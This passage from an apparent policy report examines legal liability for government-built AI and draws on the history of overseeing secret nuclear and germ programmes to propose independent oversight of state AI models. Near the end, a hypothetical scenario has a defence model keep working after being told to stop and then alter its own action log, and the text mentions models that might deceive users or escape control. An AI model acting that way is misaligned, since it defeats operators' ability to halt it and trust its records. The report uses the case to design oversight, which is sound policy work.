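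This reasoning gives agencies an incentive to write vague safety plans. An agency that commits to testing milk every week can be sued if it misses a test, while one that promises only to protect public health is probably immune. An AI agency's lawyers could likewise advise it to avoid specific commitments about testing a model. A second judge on the panel agreed with the result but called the Federal Tort Claims Act "largely a false promise" in all but minor cases.

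Some workers at the Nevada site had more success in *Prescott v. United States*, where Judge Norris and his colleagues refused to use the discretionary function exception to dismiss the claims of 220 people before trial.

Military and civilian participants in atomic weapons tests also sued the private contractors that helped to run them, as Judge Anderson recounted in a 1987 appeal. Under the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Testing Liability Act*, a suit against a test contractor over radiation now becomes a suit against the United States, subject to every exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Victims must therefore sue a government that is probably immune instead of a contractor that might have had to pay. Congress could protect the operators of AI laboratories in the same way.

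Congress eventually provided compensation through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which does not require claimants to prove that fallout made them ill. They qualify if they spent long enough in a listed area during the tests and later developed a listed disease, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. The programme now pays $100,000 to each eligible person who lived downwind, or to their survivors. It has paid over $3.3 billion to just under 52,000 people, an average of about $63,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

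The programme has helped far more people than the lawsuits did, but it started 28 years after the last of these tests. People who lived downwind in New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, did not qualify until 2025. The programme had lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it with a new expiry date. Stone (2025) criticises this arrangement for leaving survivors repeatedly unsure whether Congress will renew the programme. Survivors must file claims by the end of 2027. By 7 May 2026, officials had approved 4,180 claims under the revived programme and still had 25,566 to decide, according to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date* (2026).

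### Suing a foreign state in American courts

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in the United States. The most important exception is for commercial activity that takes place in the United States or has a direct effect there. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the government did, not why. For example, a government that buys boots for its army is acting commercially, because private companies also buy boots.

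Missouri's lawsuit against China over Covid-19 shows how much it matters whether a court considers a government's conduct commercial. Missouri accused China of mishandling the outbreak and hoarding protective equipment. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2022, but a divided appeals court revived the hoarding claim, which it considered commercial. China remained immune from the other claims, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit*.

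China did not defend itself against Missouri's lawsuit. In March 2025, the judge accepted the state's estimate of more than $8 billion in past and future damage, tripled it as federal law allows, and added 3.91% interest, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Threatens to Seize Chinese Assets Across US in $24 Billion Lawsuit* (2025). The interest comes to about $940 million a year.

Collecting the money is much harder than winning the case, and Missouri does not appear to have collected anything. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has had to wait for a period required by federal law and then formally send China the judgment before it can try to seize property such as farmland. In December 2025, Missouri's attorney general said that China had sued the state in a Wuhan court, demanding a public apology and the equivalent of $50.5 billion (Fortune, 2025).

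The same distinction could produce strange results for AI. If a foreign government sold a faulty chatbot to American companies, it would be acting commercially, and an injured user could probably sue it. If a dangerous model escaped from the same government's military laboratory and did far more damage, the government would probably be immune.

A company counts as part of a foreign state if the state owns most of its shares or if it is an "organ" of the state. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), farm workers from Latin America sued over exposure to a pesticide. Israel had owned two of the companies involved through other companies. The Supreme Court held that ownership counts only if the state directly owns a majority of the shares when the lawsuit begins.

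If Abu Dhabi's government directly owned most of the company behind the faulty chatbot, the worker would have to rely on the commercial exception to immunity. The exception would probably apply, because supplying a chatbot is something private companies do and her injury happened in the United States. If the government owned the company through a holding company, she could probably sue the chatbot company like any other foreign business, unless it qualified as an organ of the state. A company can therefore lose its immunity when its government adds a layer of ownership, even if the government keeps full control.

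Even if she won, she might not be able to collect. The developer might have little property in the United States, and American courts usually treat each state company as responsible only for its own debts. She could not normally collect from MGX's shares in American AI companies just because Abu Dhabi backed both MGX and the developer.

### Europe and Britain

European countries have their own laws on claims against public authorities, and EU law sets a minimum. In *Francovich v. Italy* (1991), the Court of Justice held that Italy could be required to compensate workers for wages they had lost because it had failed to put an EU law into effect. Under later rulings, the state must have broken a rule meant to give people rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the harm. Someone harmed by a ministry's breach of the AI Act could rely on this principle,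 but she would have to persuade a court that the duty the ministry breached was meant to protect her.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will often be more useful. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

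The directive does not clearly settle the worker's case. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that its chatbot is like the newspaper. The worker could reply that the new directive covers AI software and that a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions does not work safely.

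Public funding does not by itself exempt a developer from liability. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a Danish public hospital could be liable for a defective fluid it had made for a kidney transplant, even though the patient had paid nothing. But the new directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some national models. A company that built such a model into a commercial product would still be liable for defects in the product.

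If an EU institution had developed the chatbot, the worker would be in a weaker position. Only the EU's own courts can hear claims for compensation against the institutions, and the directive is addressed to member states. Under the EU treaties, she would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals. Her lawyer could argue that liability for defective products is now a principle common to all member states, and the treaties require the EU courts to follow such principles. However, the Court of Justice has been reluctant to hold the institutions liable without fault, so the Commission might avoid paying compensation where a private company would have to pay.

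A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters particularly for claims against public bodies, which often depend on proving fault.

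In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the government liable for its employees' torts, much as a private employer is. The Act has no general exception for discretionary decisions, although judges are reluctant to find policy choices negligent. In 1987, Parliament suspended a bar on claims by members of the armed forces, and in 2013 the Supreme Court allowed claims about the equipment of British soldiers killed in Iraq to proceed. A British soldier injured by an army chatbot might therefore get a hearing that an American soldier would not.

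| Developer of the faulty chatbot | What the worker must prove | Biggest obstacle | Who would probably pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private American company | Negligence or, in some states, a defect | Whether a chatbot's answer is a product | The company or its insurer |
| US national laboratory, contractor's mistake | Usually negligence | *Boyle* defence; state secrets | The contractor, perhaps with federal reimbursement |
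| US national laboratory, federal employee's mistake | Negligence | Discretionary exception; state secrets | The US Treasury |
| Emirati state company | Commercial activity, then the same as for a private company | Collecting the money | The company, if it has property within reach |
| EU institution | A sufficiently serious breach | No clear liability without fault | The EU budget |

### The case for immunity

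Immunity protects elected governments' power to make policy. A government might decide to release a medical chatbot that will sometimes be wrong because many patients have no doctor. A judge who sees only the patient the chatbot harmed is poorly placed to weigh her injury against the benefits to everyone else. Officials who feared lawsuits might also delay a useful system or spend their time on paperwork. These arguments apply to real policy decisions and do not explain why the government should be immune when officials could have considered policy but never did.

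Immunity also saves public money. The United States paid about $525 million under the Federal Tort Claims Act in the 2022 financial year, according to Contino and Kuersten. That was less than 0.01 per cent of federal spending, so the government could afford to be liable for more. But a widely used AI model could injure many people in the same way, so past payments are a poor guide to what that would cost.

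The second judge in *Allen* put the opposing argument in terms of fairness. If everyone benefits from a government programme, everyone should share the cost of the injuries it causes, instead of leaving it to the people who happened to be hurt. This argument applies even when the programme was a good idea and nobody was negligent.

### Compensation funds and indemnities

A no-fault fund can spread the cost of injuries without a trial, but Congress often takes away the right to sue in return. Under the U.S. Code's *Exclusivity of remedy against the United States and against contractors and subcontractors*, compensation for certain illnesses among nuclear workers replaces all other liability of the government and of the contractors that run Energy Department sites. Workers get paid more easily, but no court examines what went wrong or makes the contractor disclose its records. A fund for AI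 injuries could similarly help victims while leaving a developer's mistakes hidden.

An AI fund would also need a simple way to decide who qualified. The radiation programme uses places, dates and diseases. A fund for chatbot injuries could use conversation records to find everyone who received the same faulty advice, but a model that people downloaded and ran on their own computers would leave no central record. Such a fund also would not suit harms that are hard to trace, such as a rejected job application.

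An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Energy Department indemnifies its contractors against claims from nuclear accidents, up to a limit. This assures victims that money will be available, but it gives contractors less reason to be careful. In 1988, Congress responded by allowing the department to fine indemnified contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules, although it exempted several non-profit operators. An indemnity for AI laboratories would need similar penalties, preferably imposed by an outside regulator.

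Congress has sometimes protected contractors from lawsuits while still letting injured people sue the government. In 1976, vaccine manufacturers refused to supply a national swine flu programme unless someone else took on the legal risk, so Congress made the United States the defendant in their place. The law allowed strict liability claims and dropped the discretionary function exception for claims based on what the manufacturers and other participants had done. Congress's later law on nuclear tests did neither. A government could make the same offer to a private company that feared being sued for building a national model.

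The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity company, is a closer precedent for a state-owned AI company. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover it, and its founding law allows it to "sue and be sued". *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) arose after a boat hit a fallen power line that the company's workers were raising from a river, seriously injuring the driver and killing his passenger. The Supreme Court held that the company had no general immunity for discretionary decisions and that people could sue it over its commercial work as they would a private power company. The Court left open immunity for governmental work if a lawsuit would seriously interfere with that work. A similar clause for a state AI company would expose it to ordinary lawsuits over its public chatbot, while its work for the army might still be immune.

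## How governments have overseen their own secret hazardous programmes

Governments have long experience of overseeing their own secret and dangerous work, especially with nuclear weapons and deadly germs. No state AI project has a comparable record yet. Oversight is supposed to prevent harm, but fallout victims received compensation only decades after the bombs exploded.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

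Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and put it in charge of making nuclear weapons. In 1954 it also told the commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license those stations for safety. These two duties soon clashed. In the mid-1960s, experts working for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill about 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the estimate, and the public saw it only in 1973.

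In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its licensing work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and weapons work went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Attitudes changed more slowly than the organisation did, partly because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC.

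The split also left out the weapons sites. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted in 2002 that the department and its predecessors had held legal authority to regulate safety at their own facilities since 1946. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003), nearly all other federal facilities must meet nuclear safety standards set by the NRC and worker safety standards set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

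### What happened at the weapons sites

At Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs, operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret experiment in 1949. People downwind found out in 1986. The site also has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, dozens of which are thought to have leaked. At the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, the government lost track of roughly 1,000 tonnes of mercury, much of which escaped into the environment. It admitted this in 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, which shaped plutonium for warheads. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

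The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the damage on the government's decision to shield this work from independent oversight so that it could make as many weapons as possible. Self-regulation can't explain all of the damage, because private factories also dumped a lot of toxic waste in the 1950s, when few laws forbade it. But secrecy let the weapons sites keep dumping for longer. Journalists, local campaigners and the FBI, all outside the department, did much to expose the problems.

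### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The founding statute (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023) describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites. Congress left that conflict of interest in place and made the board an independent adviser to the secretary.

The board is supposed to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to one party, and none can have significant financial ties to the department or its contractors. Congress funds the board separately from the department.

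The secretary must give the board access to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary, including classified material, and can refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board can also hold hearings, issue subpoenas and station inspectors at the sites. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a department official, reports that the board has resident inspectors at five sites and receives more than 3,000 documents in a typical year.

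The board does not oversee some hazards, including naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and the safety of the weapons themselves. It oversees the plant where warheads are dismantled, but not their design.

The board cannot order anyone to stop work, and the statute specifically prevents it from delaying the construction of a new facility. It can make recommendations, which the secretary is free to reject but not to ignore:

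1. The board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation, except for classified parts, and invites comments from the public.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. The board can allow another 45.
4. If the secretary rejects it, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
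5. If the secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

If the danger is imminent or severe, the president makes the decision. The board can also issue binding requirements for the secretary to report on a subject.

The board's early results were good. Its members told the Senate that they had made 147 specific recommendations in six years (Conway, Eggenberger and colleagues, 1996). In response, they said, workers at Rocky Flats had repackaged all the plutonium that was touching plastic, and managers at Y-12 had corrected safety deficiencies before restarting work. The board had also pressed for agreements to end most flights over Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, to reduce the risk of a plane crashing into it. The members were describing their own achievements to the people who funded them, but Congress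 could check these specific changes.

Other problems took much longer. The board was already pressing the department to remove decaying reactor fuel from ageing pools at Hanford, and workers did not finish until 2004. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about protecting workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina from tritium, a radioactive gas. The board then required annual progress reports.

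Congress once gave the board something close to a veto by requiring it to certify that Rocky Flats was ready before operations could resume. Legislators were therefore willing to let an outside body delay weapons work, at least at a plant the FBI had recently raided.

### The 1995 advice to bring in outside regulators

In January 1995 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, asked an advisory committee whether outsiders should regulate the department's nuclear safety. According to Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, the committee concluded that the department had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny and that contamination at its sites proved self-regulation had failed. The committee wanted existing agencies to regulate essentially all safety at the sites. Grumbly (1996), the department's acting under secretary, wrote in a letter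 to the board that a task force would develop a detailed plan for the change.

The safety board opposed the idea. Conway and colleagues told the Senate that the NRC would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and an extra $150 million to $200 million a year. They expected opponents of nuclear weapons to go to court under the new rules to delay essential work, and they doubted that another agency in Washington would make local people trust the department. They also had an interest in the outcome, because an outside regulator might have made the board unnecessary.

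O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to try outside regulation before committing to it. In 1998 the NRC and OSHA simulated regulation at selected facilities. OSHA found 75 violations at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, classed 54 of them as serious and calculated that it would have fined a private operator $75,000. The NRC found nothing that would stop it from regulating similar sites. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chair Dicus (1999) told Congress that outside regulation would end the "inherent conflict of interest" in the department's double role. But the trial included no weapons facilities, so it could not show whether outside regulators could handle the most secret work.

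In February 1999 a third energy secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan because he thought it would cost more than it was worth. The department had estimated that the move to NRC regulation would cost $7 million to $23 million at the three trial sites, and warned that the Berkeley laboratory in California might have to spend another $75 million dismantling old particle accelerators. Jones, who led GAO's work on the subject, found that Berkeley had always planned to dismantle them. The $75 million came from a 1992 report, and the laboratory's newer estimate was about half as much. The NRC had also told the department that it would probably let the laboratory take its time dismantling them.

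The Department of Energy was in effect judging its own case, since it supplied the cost estimates that justified letting it keep regulating itself. Its position was essentially the same in 2002, according to GAO's later testimony to Congress, *Department of Energy*. The reform had depended on the secretary's support, and it lapsed because Congress never made it law.

### The 2018 order and Congress's response

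In May 2018 the US Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Under the order, the department also claimed the right to decide what the board needed to see. The board responded by holding public hearings.

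In December 2019, Congress amended the law to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" instead of "ready access" (notes to U.S. Code, *Board recommendations*, 2023) and to limit the grounds for refusal to the two that now apply. It also required both the board and the secretary to report to Congress twice a year on refusals of written requests. The department replaced its order.

Less helpfully, the same law stopped members from staying on after their terms ended in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Members can still stay if their leaving would cost the board its quorum, the minimum of three members it needs for formal decisions, but this exception does not help if the board has already lost its quorum.

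### The board in 2026

Joyce Connery, chair of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), retired in January 2025, which left two members and no quorum, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers had to leave in October when his term ended. Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, and her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

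The statute lets the chair act without a quorum for up to a year, but a recommendation needs the agreement of another member. Under that wording, the board lost the power to make formal recommendations when Summers left, and the year ran out in January 2026 in any case. The Spokesman-Review reported that GAO had warned the board could offer little more than non-binding advice after that. The board's recommendations were never binding, but the secretary had to answer them publicly. Lee can still send the same advice in a letter, but the secretary doesn't have to reply.

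Some of the work has continued. Before he left, Summers allowed senior staff to issue the binding reporting requirements, according to Exchange Monitor. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the staff have also kept reviewing sites such as the plutonium plant at Los Alamos.

The staff can see less than they used to. On 10 March 2026, two senior officials, one of them Sosson, told the department's field offices not to give the board draft safety standards and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority. The officials argued, correctly, that the board is an adviser, that the department is responsible for safety, and that some buildings at the sites are outside the board's remit. But the statute lets the board judge what information it needs, and Congress had rejected much the same argument in 2019, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities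 Safety Board (2026) pointed out in a letter to the secretary. The board asked for a reply within 30 days.

In January the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported delays in getting access but no formal refusals. In its next report to Congress, in July, the board (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". For example, it could not review electrical testers at Pantex, which could send stray current into a nuclear explosive if they failed. Many of the refusals came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also tests private AI models for nuclear risk. The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the restrictions at the Nevada site.

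In August the department also announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. It describes the project as a shift from checking procedures to judging results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, complained that the changes abolish standardised injury reports. They asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors had helped to write the changes.

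There is no public evidence that any of this has caused an accident. But the board's outside experts would normally be among the first to notice a growing danger, and the department is restricting them while it increases weapons production. Congress took 19 months to fix a similar problem that arose in 2018, when the board still had enough members to hold hearings and make formal recommendations.

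### Laboratories that handle dangerous germs

American laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and an inspection service in the Department of Agriculture run the program, and both have registered laboratories of their own. To reduce this conflict of interest, the inspection service leads inspections of CDC laboratories, and the CDC leads inspections of the department's laboratories.

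GAO found in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent, because it was not separate from all the laboratories it inspected. The programme had taken some steps to deal with conflicts of interest, but mostly after outsiders complained, and it had never formally assessed all the risks of its structure. GAO found that inspectors might be missing the most dangerous work, because the programme had not worked out which activities posed the highest risk.

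Unlike the nuclear safety board, these inspectors can stop work. In July 2019 the CDC suspended research on the most dangerous germs at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of problems decontaminating its waste water. The laboratory began to resume work in November. The CDC answers to the health secretary and the army to the defence secretary, so the inspectors were not suspending work at their own department's laboratory. But the CDC cited national security when it declined to explain its decision fully, and local people learned little about the danger.

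The programme has also missed serious failures. In 2014 the CDC's own staff sent anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead to colleagues in less secure laboratories, possibly exposing dozens of people. A year later, a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Dugway had been sending live samples to laboratories in every state and several foreign countries for more than a decade. In 2016 GAO counted 21 incidents since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill dangerous germs completely, but the programme had initially identified only 10 of them.

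### Treaty reviews of biodefence work

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but allows work with germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. Making a deadly strain may therefore be legal if the purpose is to test a vaccine, but not if it is to build a bomb. The treaty has no inspectors, so each government decides whether its own projects have a lawful purpose. In the United States, the departments of Defense and Homeland Security have internal groups, made up of their own officials and lawyers, that review whether the department's biodefence projects meet this requirement.

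In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it. Internal reviews had allowed both projects. Government lawyers considered the work defensive, but some officials had doubts about the bomb. The lawyers may have been right, but other countries had no chance to question them because the United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange.

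The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Britain's two nuclear regulators

Britain has both an internal and an external regulator for its nuclear weapons programme. As of 2025, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, oversaw submarine reactors and the weapons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which also regulates civilian nuclear power stations and answers to a different ministry, licensed the factories where the company AWE makes warheads.

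The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order a factory to stop work and can prosecute. In 2018 a court fined the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) £660,000 after an electrical accident that nearly injured a contractor. The ONR has also kept AWE's sites under extra supervision for years at a time because of safety shortcomings. The Ministry of Defence has owned AWE outright since 2021, so a civilian body now regulates a state-owned maker of nuclear weapons. This weakens the argument that such work is too secret for an ordinary regulator, although the ONR does not judge the design of the weapons.

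The internal regulator has been less open. In January 2012 a naval test reactor in Scotland began to show low levels of radioactivity in its cooling water. The regulator knew, and later that year it told Scotland's environment agency but asked it to tell very few people. Parliament heard about the fault in March 2014. The ministry insisted that nobody had been in danger, but as a precaution it had decided to spend about £120 million on refuelling a submarine. The ministry also stopped releasing the regulator's annual reports after the one for 2014–15.

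Britain separated the roles of customer and inspector in animal disease research after an accident in 2007. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at Pirbright, a Surrey site shared by a government-funded institute and a vaccine company, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The environment ministry inspected the site and was also one of the institute's main customers. An official review criticised this dual role, and the government gave the inspections to the independent Health and Safety Executive.

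### What the cases have in common

| Overseer | Cleared access | Power to stop work | Separate budget | Public reporting | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, regulating its own weapons sites | Complete | Yes, over itself | No | Little before the late 1980s | Contamination at Hanford, Y-12 and Rocky Flats |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Broad in law; restricted in 2018 and 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, except classified matters | No quorum since 2025; could not review Pantex testers |
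| Federal Select Agent Program | Yes | Yes | No | Yearly totals, few details | Initially identified 10 of 21 failures to kill germs |
| US treaty reviews of biodefence | Yes | Yes, through the department's leaders | No | Almost none | Other countries not told of disputed projects |
| UK Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Yes | Yes, inside the ministry | No | Annual reports until 2014–15 | Public not told of reactor fault for two years |
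| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, at warhead factories | Yes, but does not judge weapon design | Yes | Yes, mostly fees from the sites | Yes, with security limits | AWE needed extra supervision for years |

Overseers needed access to secrets, but access alone did not lead to repairs. The Department of Energy could see everything at Hanford and Y-12 for four decades. The safety board had somewhat less access and no power to stop work, yet it got plutonium repackaged and flights diverted, probably because the secretary had to respond to it publicly. In the clearest cases of an overseer stopping or punishing military work, at Fort Detrick and AWE, the inspectors answered to a different minister from the people they inspected.

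Outsiders also mattered more than the formal arrangements suggest. A newspaper could prompt the disclosure about the mercury at Y-12 because it had a legal right to request records, and a customer could discover the live anthrax from Dugway because the site had shipped it to them.

Six arrangements in two countries are too few to show how much any one feature reduces accidents. The safety board started work as the Cold War was ending, at about the same time that Hanford and Rocky Flats stopped making plutonium and plutonium parts, so both sites would probably have become safer without it. The column of known failures is also a poor way to compare overseers, because strict overseers find more faults and secretive ones report fewer. The treaty reviews, for example, have the fewest known failures in the table but also publish the least. Konisky and Teodoro could compare thousands of public and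 private facilities under the same law, but nobody can do that for nuclear weapons plants.

Even a few cases can show what is possible. Britain's experience shows that a civilian regulator can license and prosecute a maker of nuclear weapons. The American board's experience shows that an independent body can lose most of its influence if the president leaves its seats empty, even when its statute remains intact.

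### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike radiation or mercury, an AI model that wrongly flags people as security risks leaves no trace that a neighbour can measure. A state AI project could therefore hide a fault for longer than Hanford did, unless the law required it to keep records and show them to someone.

A plutonium plant also stays in one place, so the board can watch much of the American programme with inspectors at five sites. But someone can copy an AI model to another data centre in hours, and an inspector who had approved one version might not know that a different agency was running a modified copy.

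The timetable would also be too slow. If everyone used the full time allowed, an accepted recommendation would take 530 days, or more than 17 months: 30 days as a draft, 45 for the secretary's answer, 90 for a plan and a year to carry out. Leading AI developers now replace their best models within months, so an agency might stop using a model before it had finished fixing it.

Nuclear inspectors can rely on well-understood physics. They know how much plutonium can start a chain reaction, and they can check whether a store holds less than that. AI evaluators have no equivalent threshold for a model that might deceive its users or escape from its developer's control. A board that mainly checked whether an agency followed its own AI standards would do little good if the standards were wrong.

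The safety board's remit would be a particularly bad fit for AI. Congress could exclude warhead design from it because most of the danger to workers and neighbours comes from making, storing and dismantling warheads. With AI, the main hazard is usually the model itself, so an overseer who could inspect the data centre but not the model would miss most of the danger.

In other ways, AI is easier to oversee. An evaluator can run a copy of a model through thousands of simulated emergencies without hurting anyone, whereas nobody can set off an accident at Pantex to study it. AI expertise is also less concentrated in government. Most people who understand nuclear weapons have worked for a government, because only governments build them, but private companies employ many of the best AI engineers and often supply the models that agencies adapt. An overseer of government AI could therefore hire experts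 with security clearances who have never worked for the agency they are checking, though some would come from its suppliers.

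## Proposals for independent oversight of government-built models

Suppose an American defence agency has built a classified model to help plan military operations, and a command intends to start using it in a week. During a final exercise, an engineer sees the model continue a task after an operator tells it to stop, then change the log of its actions.

Proposals for overseeing government-built models differ in who checks the models, what secret information the checkers can see, what they can stop, and whom they tell. If an engineer at the agency discovered a problem with a model, a useful design would get that finding to someone outside the agency within a week and give an outsider the power to delay the launch.

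Current American rules seem to do neither. The engineer would tell a supervisor, who might tell the programme's managers and the command. No published rule appears to require any of them to tell an outside body. Their superiors have also told them to hurry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend.

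Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the wider problem a "double black box", the title of her 2025 book. Secrecy hides a programme from outsiders, and even insiders may not understand how the model reaches its decisions. In *The Double Black Box*, her summary for Just Security, she argues that no single overseer can solve this and that Congress, courts, government lawyers, whistleblowers and allies will all have to help.

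### One law for public and private developers

The simplest reform is a law that holds government agencies to the same rules as other developers. One bill that could do this is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which, according to Tech Policy Press, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. Such a law would help in the test case only if it also covered classified systems.

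The Clean Air Act, which also binds federal agencies, offers a way to handle national security. The president can exempt a federal source of pollution for up to a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it, and must report the exemptions to Congress. Under a similar AI law, an agency that found a fault in its model would have to report it to a regulator, which could delay the launch unless the president signed an exemption. The president might sign within hours, but Congress would later learn who made the decision.

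A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would instead put new duties only on private suppliers. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it was serious.

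The bill would not require a report on the planning model if the agency had built it itself. If a contractor had built it, the report could arrive on the day of the launch and would go to the department that wanted to launch the model.

### A regulator in another ministry

Governments can also put the regulator under a different minister from the developer, as Britain does with the civilian inspectors who license its warhead factories. In the test case, the defence secretary could not order such a regulator to keep quiet. But the regulator would need staff with security clearances and a legal right to be told about faults. Without that right, it might learn of the problem later than a regulator in the developer's own ministry would.

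Putting the regulator and the developer in separate departments protects the regulator only from the developer's minister. An American president is in charge of both departments and could settle a dispute between them in the developer's favour.

### Outside assessors with security clearances

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research and development centres to check the government's secret assessments of frontier models. Universities, companies or non-profits run these centres for federal agencies. The proposal names four centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Pentagon would choose which centres took part.

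The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the government would not have to open its models to a new kind of organisation. This partly answers the secrecy objection. The Federation accepts that another layer of checking would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. The centres would advise, and federal agencies would make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud computing, works in a similar way.

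The Federation argues that the centres would be independent because their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. This is a good argument for private developers, but a centre assessing a Pentagon model would depend on the organisation it is judging.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. This relationship is supposed to help the centre give objective advice, and its experts may well be frank, but they would know that the centre's next contract depended on that agency. Some centres, such as Los Alamos, are also developers.

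A different sponsor would reduce this dependence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes giving the Commerce Department a new research centre, whose tasks would include evaluating models. If that centre assessed the Pentagon's model, its funding would not depend on the defence secretary. Its staff would still need the Pentagon's permission to see the model, unless Congress gave them a right of access.

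In the test case, a research centre would learn about the altered log only if it was still testing the model in the final week, and it could not delay the launch. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls for technical bodies with security clearance to check whether contractual safeguards work in classified deployments. Assessors who kept monitoring a model in use would be more likely to notice a late fault than those who had finished months earlier.

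### An advisory safety board

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* suggests a standing body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes and can see classified information. In *Opening Statement*, Bogen told the board that independent agencies could keep security agencies from having to "grade their own homework".

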